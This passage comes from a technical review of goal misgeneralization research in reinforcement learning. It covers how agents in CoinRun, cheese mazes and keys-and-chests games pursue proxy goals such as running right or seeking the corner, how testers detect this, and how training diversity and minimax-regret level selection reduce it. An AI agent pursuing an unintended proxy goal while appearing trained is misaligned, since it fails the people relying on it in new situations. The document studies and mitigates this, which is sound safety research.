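If the controls show that an agent plays well but disregards the intended goal, several proxy goals may still fit its behavior. The tester then needs levels where those proxies would lead to different behavior.

The clearest example is the permeable wall in CoinRun, which the agent passed through all 114 times it got there. The agent's goal could plausibly have been "reach the wall" rather than "move right", because the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. But if the agent had even a 3% chance of stopping there each time, it would have had only about a 3% chance of passing through all 114 times.

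The result rules out one rival explanation but leaves others. An agent that always presses right and an agent that tries to get as far right as possible would both go through the wall. To tell them apart, a tester could build a level in which the agent has to go left first to get farther right.

In the maze with a yellow gem and a red line, the agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, and sampling error puts the true rate between about 83% and 95%. The game shrinks each image from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek later found that this made line-shaped objects vanish about half of the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time. Some of the agent's apparent preference for the gem may therefore have come from not seeing the line.

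They removed this difference by redrawing the objects in pure colours and using only 5 by 5 mazes without dead ends. This cut the training time per agent from 40 hours to about 40 minutes, so they could train over 1,000 agents and run more than 10 million test episodes. As a baseline, they measured how often an agent heading for a yellow line stepped on an invisible object. This happened about 20% of the time, so they treated choosing an object in 80% of trials as a full preference for it.

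In the first experiment, 100 agents were trained to reach a yellow line, differing only in the random seed, a number that determines the network's starting weights and the levels it trains on. Most of them strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment, but several had no preference and played just as well. When the choice was between the yellow gem and a green line, many agents chose the line and others still chose the gem.

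These agents had trained on the same task but disagreed because of how computers store colour. An image consists of three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is high in both red and green. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line from either the red or the green grid. An agent that uses the red grid can see a yellow gem but not a green line, so it goes for the gem, while an agent that uses the green grid can see both. Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that the choice between the grids is arbitrary and that much of the apparent preference for a colour or a shape results from it.

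They tested this explanation by training 100 more agents on plain black backgrounds. Given a choice between a red line and a green line, about as many agents preferred red as green. An agent's preference between the lines partly predicted whether it would choose a yellow gem over a red line, explaining a little over half of the variation between agents (R² = 0.56). The explanation is good but incomplete. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, which suggests that it had also learned something about shape.

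These experiments change how the original result should be interpreted. "The agent wants yellow things" reasonably described its behavior in the test, but for many agents "goes to whatever is bright in the red grid" would have predicted more of their behavior. People don't see the red grid separately, so a tester who listed an object's features by eye would probably have missed it.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek also show that repeating training a few times can establish little. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with different seeds and found that they kept choosing the gem over a red line. But a test with a red line doesn't reveal most of the differences between seeds, so the agents could behave alike on it and still have learned to detect the goal in different ways. In a last experiment, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, and exactly one played well but strongly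 preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If one run in 500 produces such an agent, a developer would have to train about 1,500 agents to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Ramanauskas and Şimşek caution that their simplified mazes may have been too uniform for the agents to learn anything more general.

### When the proxy depends on the maze

A single trained network can pursue different goals in different places. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* measured this for the network trained with cheese in the top-right 5 by 5 cells, which sometimes went to the corner and sometimes to the cheese. The researchers ran it in 10,000 mazes. They discarded mazes where the cheese was still in that region and mazes without a decision square, the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. That left 5,239 mazes in which the network had to choose between the cheese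 and the corner.

The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. A tester who knew only that the agent had a proxy goal of reaching the corner would have expected far fewer successes.

The researchers then asked whether features of the maze could predict when the network would reach the cheese. They used logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, and measured its accuracy on mazes held out from the fitting. Three distances were enough to get 82.4% right:

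- the straight-line distance from the top-right corner to the cheese
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

Always guessing "reaches the cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time, so using the three distances to predict the outcome removed a bit more than a third of the errors. The network's choice therefore depends at least partly on the maze. The straight-line distance to the cheese still helped to predict the outcome after the researchers had accounted for the number of steps, which it would not have done if the choice depended only on the length of the walk. The researchers infer that seeing the cheese nearby triggers the pursuit of it. The findings were mostly the same for over a dozen other networks trained with the cheese confined to regions of other sizes.

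The controls described earlier would fill a gap in this evidence. The regression predicts whether the network reached the cheese, but in some mazes it reached neither the cheese nor the corner. Some failures to reach the cheese could therefore be due to lost skill, which might also be more common when the cheese is far away. Counting corner arrivals separately would show how many were. Predictions based on the three distances were also wrong for 17.6% of the mazes, so the distances only partly determine the choice.

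*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* uses a simpler method that shows much the same thing. The researchers kept one maze and starting point fixed, put the cheese in each of 122 possible positions, and coloured each position by the reward the agent earned. Agents trained with more distinguishing levels, or with more advanced methods, reached the cheese in more positions. Some maps had blind spots, the researchers' term for positions where an otherwise reliable agent did badly. A tester could make such a map without already suspecting the corner, since it only involves moving the cheese. A band of successes around one corner would suggest the proxy.

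### One ranking for each agent

If an agent's choice depends on what is in front of it, its behaviour in new situations might follow no pattern. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* contains the largest test of this so far, with 108 agents trained in 8 by 8 mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents trained on one object each, and copies of them then trained on a second object to produce the other 96.

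The researchers tested every agent on all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, some of which had a colour or shape that no agent had been trained to pursue. They ran 100 episodes per pair and recorded how often the agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps.

To see whether the choices were consistent, they gave each object a score for each agent, using the Elo system that ranks chess players. If objects A and B have scores V_A and V_B, the predicted probability that the agent chooses A is

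1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

No set of scores would fit an agent whose choices went in circles, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The researchers fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would prefer in the rest. The predictions were correct in 89.73% of cases, compared with about 50% for guessing. That average covers a larger set of 298 agents, some of them trained with a distracting object in the maze, and excludes near-ties, where the agent's preference was under 10 percentage points.

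So most agents had something close to a single ranking of objects, although each had seen at most two of these pairs in training, and those trained without a distracting object had seen none. The ranking often reflected earlier training as well as the most recent. For example, an agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. Agents trained in two stages showed the same pattern on average.

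When the two objects shared a feature, the first stage of training interfered with the second. An agent that trained on a red diamond and then a red cross came to value red even more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent that had trained only on the red cross. Tests should therefore cover whatever the agent was rewarded for in earlier stages of training, as well as in the final one.

These agents usually followed shape rather than colour, the opposite of the original gem result. There were exceptions, such as the agent trained only on a red diamond, which mostly went for red. The two sets of experiments used different networks, image sizes and object drawings, any of which could explain the different results. It isn't safe to assume that a new agent will favour either colour or shape.

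### Predicting the ranking from the training

The researchers also tried to predict each agent's preferences from a description of its training alone. Their model, called latent policy gradients, represents an agent by ten numbers, one for each colour and shape, in place of the network's 4.8 million parameters. It gives an object with features φ the value

v = φ · Sw

where w contains the ten numbers and S is a table that describes how readily agents learn each feature and which features they confuse. The model then simulates training. When the only object in the maze is the goal, it sets the probability that the agent reaches it to e^v / (1 + e^v), and adjusts w until the object's value reaches a fixed target, 1/τ. The constant τ reflects how imperfectly the agents carry out their task. The adjustment is

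w_new = w_old + [(1/τ − v_old) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ

The important term is 1/τ − v_old, the difference between the target and the object's current value. If earlier training has made the object fairly attractive, there is little left to learn.

A simplified case shows how this produces the effects above. Suppose the target is 1, every feature starts at 0, and the agent learns all features equally easily and never confuses them. Training on a red diamond gives red and diamond 0.5 each. A red cross is already worth 0.5 because it is red, so training on it adds only another 0.5, split between red and cross. Red ends at 0.75, diamond stays at 0.5 and cross gets 0.25. This agent would lean towards a blue diamond over a blue cross, even though it was most recently trained to fetch a cross.

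The researchers fitted 57 constants (55 entries of S, plus τ and a starting value) to the behaviour of all 298 agents. The table shows the average prediction error, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between predicted and observed outcomes (0 is perfect). The middle column shows the error for agents whose training histories the researchers left out of the fit. The last column shows the error for two-stage agents when the researchers fitted the model to one-stage agents.

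| Model | Error on held-out training histories | Error on two-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Same model, ignoring the order of stages | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Same model, last stage only | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Equal odds for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The model does much better than equal odds, and its error on held-out histories is almost the same as on the fitted ones (0.151). Leaving out the earlier stage makes it clearly worse. Ignoring the order of the stages hardly changes the error on held-out histories, although the researchers found that order affected some individual agents. When they fitted the model to all the agents, it identified the preferred object correctly in 87.71% of clear cases, or 79.03% if they left out episodes where the agent reached neither object. Both figures are for agents the model was fitted to, so they are less informative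 about prediction than the errors in the table.

A tester could not yet use this on a new system. Fitting the constants requires many agents that share the same design and have already been tested, and the model only includes features that somebody has listed. It cannot represent "move right" or "go to the corner". The researchers studied one kind of network, one learning algorithm and one type of maze, with a single seed for each training history. They argue that many similar histories partly make up for the missing repeats. That is reasonable for the averages, but in the colour-and-shape experiments the seed alone could change an agent's preferences, so the findings about individual agents are less certain.

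### How many tests a mixed goal requires

These agents differ in whether they have one proxy goal or a mixture. The CoinRun agent comes close to having one, since it went through the wall every time. The maze network has at least two, and the distance to the cheese helps determine which it follows. The fairly stable rankings in the object-pair tests don't conflict with the maze result, because the researchers placed the objects at random and averaged over 100 mazes for each pair, which would hide any effect of distance. An agent can rank crosses above diamonds overall and still go to a diamond that is next to it.

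A few tests can show that something is wrong with an agent, but not what its goal is. The maze network reached the cheese in 71.4% of the mazes where it had a choice, so a tester who picked three of those mazes at random would have a 36% chance of seeing it succeed in all of them. With ten mazes, the chance falls to about 3%. Ten random mazes are therefore very likely to reveal the problem, but the network could succeed in all ten if the tester chose mazes with the cheese close to the decision square.

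Finding out when the agent follows the proxy takes far more episodes. If it does so about half the time in a given type of situation, 100 episodes measure that rate to within about 10 percentage points. Dividing the mazes into five bands by distance to the cheese would then take 500 episodes. Dividing each band into five more by a second distance would make 25 combinations and take 2,500 episodes. In small games, this takes very little computation. A stable ranking reduces the work, because scores for 24 items can give most of the information in the 276 pairwise comparisons between them.

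All these numbers apply to a single trained network. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results suggest that developers should repeat the tests if they retrain the network with a new seed, even if nothing else in the training changes.

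## How much training diversity removed the proxy goal

The obvious remedy for a known proxy goal is to retrain the agent on levels where pursuing the proxy loses reward. Researchers have tried this in CoinRun, mazes, and keys and chests, and it generally worked with enough such levels, though the number needed varied a lot between games.

### Random coins in 2% of levels

Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents with the coin placed randomly in different percentages of levels and at the right-hand end in the rest. They then tested all the agents on levels with randomly placed coins. Agents trained with random placement in just 2% of levels ran past the coin much less often, and higher percentages helped further. At their usual 100,000 training levels, 2% is about 2,000 levels.

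Later descriptions disagree about how large the effect was. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* says that 2% "prevents" goal misgeneralization in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues claim only that 2% helps greatly, and they chart the rates without giving the numbers. A reader of jbkjr and Langosco's (2021) forum post about the first version of the experiment, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, commented that 2% had cut the failure rate to about a third.

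A cut of that size still leaves a serious problem. For example, an agent that ran past the coin in a hypothetical 60% of levels before the change would still do so in 20% afterwards. Langosco and colleagues did not test any share between 0 and 2%, so their experiment doesn't show how small a share would have had some effect.

The same reader noticed that agents died or got stuck more often when more of their training levels had randomly placed coins. He guessed that they had learned that running right was not enough but had not become good at whatever else was needed. Fetching a coin from an arbitrary platform may also be harder than running to the end, which would give an agent that goes for coins more chances to fail. Nobody has tested either explanation. A tester who retrains an agent with random coins should count deaths and stalls again afterward, because the retraining may have turned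 some of the earlier failures into these instead of removing them.

### How far the reward has to move

Shah and colleagues varied the range of coin positions in their own version of CoinRun. They placed the coin at random between a chosen point and the right-hand end, in steps of 10% of the level's length, and let it drop onto the nearest solid surface. They trained agents with 10 seeds on a pool of almost 100 million levels and measured the average reward over 1,000 episodes.

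Agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, so they probably touched it only by accident. Agents trained with coins in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere.

In steps of 10%, that range contains only three positions, and two of them are away from the end. The coin was therefore moved in about two thirds of the training levels, though never very far. This result and the 2% result measure different things, so neither confirms the other.

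Langosco and colleagues ran a similar experiment in the maze, with less encouraging results. They placed the cheese at random within a region in the top-right corner and increased the region's size from 1 to 16, in mazes of up to 25 by 25 cells. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze. But they still used location as a proxy unless the region was quite large, which the researchers found somewhat surprising.

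The maze network described in the previous section trained with the cheese placed in a 5 by 5 region, yet in some mazes it still went to the corner instead of the cheese. This is surprising because even a region that small contradicts the simplest version of the proxy. If the cheese is equally likely to be in any cell of the region, it is outside the corner cell in 24 out of 25 mazes.

One possible explanation is that an agent can still do well in these mazes by following a slightly different proxy, which is to go to the top-right area and then to any cheese nearby. If this adds 10 steps, the agent loses only about 1% of its reward. In CoinRun, an agent that runs past the coin often ends the episode with nothing, even if the coin was close to the end. That would explain why a short range was enough in CoinRun but not in the maze, though no experiment has compared the two directly.

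The share of levels in which the reward moves is therefore an incomplete measure of training diversity. How much reward the agent loses by following the proxy in those levels also matters.

### Three grid worlds with measured thresholds

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* contains the most systematic measurements of how many distinguishing levels an agent needs in training to avoid learning the proxy goal. A distinguishing level is one where pursuing the proxy can earn the agent less intended reward. The researchers built three games, each on a 13 by 13 grid in which every free square has a 25% chance of becoming a wall. An episode lasts at most 128 steps.

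- **Cheese in the corner.** The mouse earns a point for reaching the cheese, which is normally in the top-left corner. In distinguishing levels, the cheese can be anywhere.
- **Cheese on a dish.** The cheese normally lies on a dish, and both can be anywhere in the maze. In distinguishing levels, the program places them separately. Touching either one ends the episode, so a mouse that goes to the dish first never gets the cheese.
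- **Keys and chests.** As in the game described earlier, the mouse earns points only for opening chests. Normal levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, and distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests.

The researchers trained agents in each game by domain randomization, drawing every level at random from a fixed mix. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in the mix from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. They then tested the agents on distinguishing levels. The table shows roughly what share the agents needed before they pursued the intended goal.

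| Game | Proxy goal | Distinguishing levels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the corner | about 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the dish | about 1% |
| Keys and chests | Collect keys as well as chests | about 10% |

These thresholds are only accurate to an order of magnitude. The agent also learns nothing from some of the levels meant to distinguish the true goal from the proxy. In the corner game, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese in about 7% of these levels, so a nominal 10% share of distinguishing levels is closer to 9%.

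Agents in the two cheese games trained for 200 million steps. Each round of training used 256 levels for 128 steps each, so an agent met about 1.6 million levels in total. With a 1% share, about 15,000 of those were distinguishing, but agents in the corner game still learned to go to the corner.

### What Theorem 1 permits

The earlier bound on average scores comes from the proof of Theorem 1 in the same paper. As before, every return lies between 0 and 1, *a* and *b* are the shares of distinguishing levels in training and deployment, and *C* is the amount of return the agent can lose in each of those levels by pursuing the proxy. Training rarely finds a perfect policy, so suppose it may stop at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible.

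Theorem 1 states that if *a* ≤ ε, there is a policy π that satisfies all three of these conditions:

1. V_train(π) ≥ max V_train − ε
2. V′_deploy(π) = max V′_deploy
3. V_deploy(π) < max V_deploy − bC

V and V′ are again the average intended and proxy rewards, now taken over all training or deployment levels. The first condition means π counts as successfully trained. The second means it pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment, and the third means it loses more than *bC* of the intended reward by doing so.

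To see how this works, suppose that 2% of training levels are distinguishing and that training stops within 5% of the best return, so *a* = 0.02 and ε = 0.05. Assume that the best policy earns 0.95 on average in both kinds of level. Now take a policy that always pursues the proxy and earns nothing in distinguishing levels. Its average return in training is

0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.931

This policy's average return is only 0.019 below the best possible, within the margin of 0.05, so it counts as trained even though it fails every distinguishing level. If 90% of deployment levels are distinguishing, its average return falls to 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095, while the best policy still averages 0.95.

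The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible. A policy that goes for the coin in every level also counts as trained, and it earns slightly more reward. The learning algorithm and the network determine which policy the agent learns, and the theorem places no conditions on either. The theorem is therefore consistent with the CoinRun experiment, where placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels was enough to produce most of the improvement.

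For the same reason, the theorem can't predict the thresholds in the table. The researchers did not measure ε for their training runs, and an agent may learn the intended goal long before its training would rule out the proxy.

The same arithmetic does give a rough idea of how many distinguishing levels would exclude a proxy. If the proxy costs an average of *L* in each distinguishing level, it lowers the overall average by *aL*. The policy no longer counts as trained once

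aL > ε, or a > ε / L

With ε = 0.05 and *L* = 0.95, this takes just over 5% of levels. If the proxy only causes a detour, so that *L* is 0.2, it takes more than 25%. Mixed goals like the maze network's are harder to remove than pure ones, because an agent that follows the proxy in only half of the distinguishing levels loses half as much, which doubles the share needed.

### Why the thresholds differ

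Researchers have proposed several reasons why some proxies are harder to remove than others, but have tested only some of them.

The clearest test concerns how prominent the proxy is in the agent's observations. Agents in these grid worlds receive a stack of grids of zeros and ones, each showing where one kind of thing is. In the dish game, the researchers used one grid for the cheese and six identical grids for the dish, to encourage the mouse to follow the dish.

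When the dish's input was cut to one grid, the mice were fairly good at pursuing the cheese even with few distinguishing levels in training. Adding more copies of that grid made goal misgeneralization much more likely. The levels and the reward stayed the same, so the difference must come from how easily the network could learn to use the dish's position. A developer can't assume that a share of distinguishing levels that worked once will still work after the agent's inputs change.

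The researchers also tested longer training in the dish game, with three seeds. At a share of 0.1%, 200 million steps were not enough, but the mice gradually stopped misgeneralizing with more training. At lower shares, extra training helped less and less, and even after 1.5 billion steps the mice were worse at pursuing the cheese than mice trained for 200 million steps with most of the adversarial methods covered in the next section.

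This fits the theorem, since longer training should bring the agent closer to the best return and so reduce ε. But longer training also shows the agent more distinguishing levels. At a share of 0.1%, it sees about 1,600 of them in 200 million steps and about 12,000 in 1.5 billion. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

A third test limited how far the cheese could be from the corner in the corner game's distinguishing levels. Agents trained with domain randomization did badly at every limit, even when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, so the test revealed little about that method. The share of distinguishing levels was evidently too low for distance to matter.

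Other explanations remain untested. Proxies such as keys may be easier to learn because they come up more often, but nobody has varied that frequency while keeping everything else the same. Keys and chests also penalizes the proxy more mildly than the other two games do. A mouse that collects too many keys reaches the chests late but may still open them, so *L* is small. This could explain the 10% threshold in that game, but not the threshold in the corner game, where a mouse that stays in the corner gets nothing.

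The simplicity of the required actions might also matter. jbkjr and Langosco propose that CoinRun agents learn to run to the end of the level because "move as far right as possible" is such a simple rule. The reader quoted earlier pointed out that going to the corner of a maze is much more complicated. He suggested that a proxy might take fewer examples to correct when it is only slightly simpler than the intended goal. By that reasoning, CoinRun's proxy should be hard to remove, since running right is much simpler than finding a coin, but placing the coin randomly in a small share of levels removed much of it.

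### Were the agents just given ambiguous data?

A natural objection is that these agents did nothing wrong, because their training was underspecified. It seems unfair to blame an agent for learning an unintended goal that fits all its feedback.

The objection is correct for the original CoinRun and corner-maze agents. Langosco and colleagues describe those environments as underspecified and conclude that goal misgeneralization is unavoidable there if the learning algorithm's inductive biases don't match the intended behaviour.

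The objection doesn't apply to the agents that kept a proxy goal after their training had contradicted it. The mice in the corner game kept it after about 15,000 levels in which the cheese could be anywhere. In keys and chests, picking up a key never earned a reward.

Shah and colleagues give another example, a game called Monster Gridworld. The agent gains a point for each apple it collects and loses one whenever a monster hits it. It can also pick up shields, which earn no points themselves. When a monster runs into an agent with a shield, both the monster and the shield are destroyed. The best strategy is to focus on shields while there are monsters and on apples afterwards.

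The researchers trained one agent on episodes of only 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present. When they ran it for 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. Its training had rewarded every apple and never a shield, which was enough to distinguish the two goals, but the agent had rarely encountered situations where collecting shields was useless.

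The agent collected fewer shields and more apples than one that always preferred shields would have, so its goal was not entirely wrong. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which did include time without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on the full 200 steps.

A defender of the objection could reasonably reply that the data were still ambiguous in practice, because the agent lost so little reward by ignoring the evidence against the proxy. This is essentially what Theorem 1 describes. But it makes the designer's job harder, because they also have to check that an agent pursuing the proxy would lose a noticeable amount of reward.

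### Choosing what to vary

In CoinRun, adding more levels did not remove the proxy goal when the coin's position didn't vary. Shah and colleagues' pool of training levels was about a thousand times as large as Langosco and colleagues', but their agents still ignored the coin.

Which kind of training diversity helps depends on the proxy. In Monster Gridworld, longer episodes helped, though a designer could easily see episode length as a technical setting rather than a form of diversity. Another agent followed a misleading bot around the coloured spheres. Its developers proposed training with a wider range of bots, since more varied terrain would not have taught the agent when to stop following.

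A developer who doesn't know the proxy could randomize every feature on a list, each in 10% of the training levels. If each level changed only one feature, the list could have at most ten. Changing features independently allows a longer list, because one level can change several of them. With 20 features, about 12% of levels (0.9²⁰) would have no changes, but levels would have two changes on average, which could make the game harder to learn.

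This approach doesn't require knowing the proxy, but it only works for features that somebody has thought to list. Any sensible list for CoinRun would include the coin's position, but a list for Monster Gridworld might omit episode length.

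## Training when the informative situations are rare or carry no reward

A developer who knows the proxy can remove it by adding enough distinguishing levels to training. Otherwise, the developer has to work with whatever levels are available. If these happen to include a few distinguishing levels with the correct reward, the developer can try to find them and train on them more often. Sometimes the developer can collect levels from the new situation but has no reward for them. Sometimes nothing separates the proxy from the intended goal until the agent is already in use, and the remaining option is for the agent to notice that something has changed and ask for help.

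### Looking for levels with high regret

Ordinary training raises the agent's average return, and a few bad levels hardly affect an average. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proposes training on regret instead. An agent's regret in a level is the best achievable return there minus the return the agent gets:

G(π, θ) = max V(·, θ) − V(π, θ)

Suppose a mouse can reach the cheese in ten steps, and each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.99. (The researchers used 0.999, which makes delay matter less.) The reward comes on the tenth step, after nine steps of delay, so the best return is 0.99⁹, or about 0.91. A mouse that goes to the corner and stays there gets 0, so its regret is about 0.91. When the cheese is in the corner, the same mouse takes the shortest route to it, so its regret is 0.

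If the cheese is away from the corner in one maze in a thousand, the mouse's average regret is about 0.0009, which is too small to influence training much. If an adversary, a program that chooses the training levels, selects those with the highest regret, it picks only the maze with the cheese away from the corner, and the mouse's average regret rises to 0.91. The mouse can only reduce this by learning to fetch the cheese. Once it does, its regret in that maze falls and the adversary picks others.

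The adversary needs no information about the proxy because it only compares the intended reward the mouse earned with what the mouse could have earned. It would find the maze just as easily if the mouse had learned to seek the darkest square.

Minimax expected regret is the goal of keeping regret as low as possible on the worst mix of levels an adversary could choose. Theorem 2 of the same paper gives the guarantee that ordinary training lacks. Suppose training may stop at any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable. Then for every such policy π,

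V_deploy(π) ≥ max V_deploy − ε

The proof has three steps:

1. The mix of levels in deployment is one that the adversary could have chosen, so the policy's regret there is no higher than its worst-case regret.
2. Its worst-case regret is at most ε above the lowest achievable, because training stopped there.
3. The lowest achievable is zero. The policy observes the whole level, so a single policy can play optimally in all of them.

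The policy's regret in deployment is therefore at most ε. In the earlier example for Theorem 1, with ε = 0.05, ordinary training could accept a policy that averaged 0.095 in deployment when 0.95 was possible. Under Theorem 2, a policy would average at least 0.90. The bound doesn't depend on the share of distinguishing levels in training or on the proxy goal, so it covers lost skills as well as wrong goals.

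However, the guarantee holds in full only if the adversary can choose any level that might occur in deployment and finds the worst mix. If the adversary falls somewhat short, the guarantee weakens in proportion. The agent must also see everything relevant about the level. If two levels look identical but require different moves, no policy can do well in both, so some regret is unavoidable. An adversary may then concentrate on those levels, leaving the agent no incentive to improve elsewhere. The researchers prove a weaker version of the theorem for this case.

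The researchers also tried an adversary that chose levels where the agent's return was low, rather than levels where its regret was high. In most runs of the corner game, about 80% of the levels it collected had cheese that the mouse couldn't reach, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels. The agents learned so little that they failed even in ordinary mazes. An impossible maze gives a low return but no regret, because no agent could do better there, so an adversary that correctly measures regret ignores it.

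### Level replay and ACCEL

No program can search every possible level, so the experiments approximated the search with two forms of unsupervised environment design, in which an adversary chooses the levels throughout training. Researchers developed this approach to help agents learn faster and become more skilful, and this study tested whether it also affects their goals.

The simpler method, robust prioritized level replay, keeps a buffer of 4,096 levels. It alternates at random between two kinds of round:

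- **Search.** The generator produces 256 new levels from the ordinary mix. The agent plays them without learning from them, and the program estimates its regret in each. Levels with high estimates enter the buffer and push out those with lower ones.
- **Replay.** The program picks levels from the buffer, favouring those with high estimated regret. The agent trains on them, and the program updates their estimates.

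There are about two search rounds for every replay round. The second method, ACCEL, uses equal numbers of search and replay rounds and adds an editing step after each replay. It copies the levels the agent has just played, makes 12 small random changes to each copy, and estimates the agent's regret on the results. In the main experiments on the corner game, an edit could add or remove a wall or move the mouse's starting point, but could not move the cheese. Editing could therefore turn one distinguishing level into many similar ones, but could not create the first one.

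This helps because the agent can train more often on the rare distinguishing levels. At the lowest share tested, one level in 100,000 was distinguishing. Over 200 million training steps, domain randomization gives the agent about 16 such levels, each of which it normally plays once. In the same number of steps, level replay searches about 3.1 million new levels and finds about 31 distinguishing ones, which it can replay for as long as their estimated regret stays high. ACCEL finds only about 16 but can make more by editing them. The searching roughly doubled the training time in the two cheese games, from 40 to 80 minutes on one graphics processor.

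Everything then depends on the regret estimates. The program can measure the return the agent gets, but it also needs the best possible return. The researchers compared two ways of obtaining it:

- **Max-latest** uses the highest return the agent has ever achieved on that level and subtracts the average return it gets there now.
- **Oracle-latest** calculates the best possible return exactly and subtracts the same average.

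In the cheese games, the oracle finds the shortest path to the cheese. In keys and chests, it compares 21,600 orders for collecting the keys and chests. Few real tasks allow such a calculation, so the researchers present the oracle as a stand-in for better estimators that may exist in future. Max-latest needs no knowledge of the game and is close to what developers can use today.

### Results in the three grid worlds

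The researchers tested the adversarial methods at the same shares of distinguishing levels as domain randomization.

| Game | Share needed with domain randomization | Result when an adversary chose the levels |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | about 10% | Every version reliable at 1%, some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a dish | about 1% | Reliable at some shares where domain randomization failed |
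| Keys and chests | about 10% | ACCEL with the oracle reliable at every positive share; ACCEL with max-latest worse than domain randomization |

ACCEL with the oracle performed best overall. In all three games, its agents pursued the intended goal at every nonzero share of informative levels tested, down to one in 100,000. Level replay with max-latest was generally the least robust of the adversarial methods, but it still beat domain randomization in the cheese games.

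The researchers also recorded which levels the adversary selected. Distinguishing levels made up a larger share of these than of the underlying mix in every case except keys and chests with max-latest, where agents also did badly. This is good evidence that the extra distinguishing levels, rather than some other feature of the training, caused the improvement.

Another result supports the same explanation. Giving the agent more copies of the dish's position had hurt domain randomization in the dish game, but it made little difference to the adversarial methods, and the adversary found distinguishing levels at about the same rate. A prominent proxy may be easier for the agent to learn, but the agent loses just as much reward by pursuing it.

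#### When the regret estimate is wrong

Keys and chests shows how max-latest can fail. Take a level with ten keys and three chests, in which a good agent could open all three chests for a return of about 2.9. An agent that hoards keys opens one chest late in the episode, for about 0.9, and has never done better on this level. These numbers are invented, but they show the problem:

- true regret: 2.9 − 0.9 = 2.0
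- max-latest estimate: 0.9 − 0.9 = 0

The same agent might once have earned 2.9 on an ordinary level with three keys and ten chests but now average 2.4. The difference of 0.5 is its estimated regret, so the adversary keeps this level and discards the one that would have exposed the proxy.

The regret estimate works only if the agent has already done well on the level. In the cheese games this can easily happen by accident, since the mouse only has to wander onto the cheese. The best return for the level stays on record, so the estimated regret is high whenever the mouse later ignores the cheese. To open three scarce chests quickly, an agent has to make several correct choices in a row, and the researchers think agents rarely did this by chance.

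With these faulty estimates, ACCEL did even worse than level replay, probably because it also made copies of the wrong levels. This complicates the researchers' argument that the approach should improve as AI systems become more capable because those systems could also serve as better adversaries. Tasks are likely to become more complex too, which would make a good return harder to reach by accident. A better adversary therefore has to be better at estimating what return is possible as well as at producing new levels.

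#### When no training level is distinguishing

Level replay can't find distinguishing levels if their share is exactly zero. The main version of ACCEL has the same limitation, because its edits never move the cheese out of the corner. The researchers tested three other sets of edits to see how much this mattered.

In one version, the last edit redrew the cheese's position according to the original mix, which usually put it back in the corner. This version could create new distinguishing levels but rarely did, and most of its copies of existing ones reverted to ordinary levels. It did worse than the version that didn't move the cheese. Another version applied this edit to only some of the copies, and its results were between those two. The last version moved the cheese to a random square in every edited maze. With both regret estimates, it filled the buffer with distinguishing levels even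 when the original mix contained none.

When the share is zero, success for a developer who doesn't know the proxy therefore depends on what the editing program can change. In CoinRun, a program limited to what the original generator varied would have changed platforms, crates and obstacles but left the coin at the right-hand end. If the program could move any object, it would eventually have moved the coin, and the adversary would have kept the levels where this caused regret. The developer still has to list the features to vary, as with ordinary randomization, but no longer has to guess which ones matter or how often to change them.

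#### The reward has to be right in unusual levels

The researchers assume that the reward is correct in the distinguishing levels, but acknowledge that in practice it may be wrong in exactly these cases, because such cases are rare and designers may not have thought about them.

For example, a programmer might have written the maze reward as "one point for reaching the corner square" because the cheese was always there. The mistake makes no difference while the cheese is in the corner. If the cheese were elsewhere, a corner-seeking mouse would still earn full reward and have zero regret, so the adversary would not select that level. A developer who uses this method should therefore check what earned reward in a sample of the levels the adversary selects. The sample may also reveal the proxy, because it shows where the agent does badly.

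### Using new levels that have no reward

A developer may have levels from the new situation but no reward for them, which makes regret impossible to calculate. The paper *CoinRun* describes a different approach for that game, called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). ACE learns two reward functions that both fit the training data but differ on the new levels.

The procedure went as follows:

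1. The agent trained in the ordinary game and recorded which situations earned reward. Each record contained the last two screen images and the agent's action.
2. It explored 50 new levels with randomly placed coins, moving mostly to the right, and saved the images from the first 50 time steps of each. It received no reward there.
3. The algorithm compared the new images with the rewarded and unrewarded ones from training and produced two candidate reward functions. One corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.
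4. A person looked at two images, each of which scored highly on one candidate, and chose the one that showed the intended goal.
5. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps on the new levels, using the chosen candidate as its reward.

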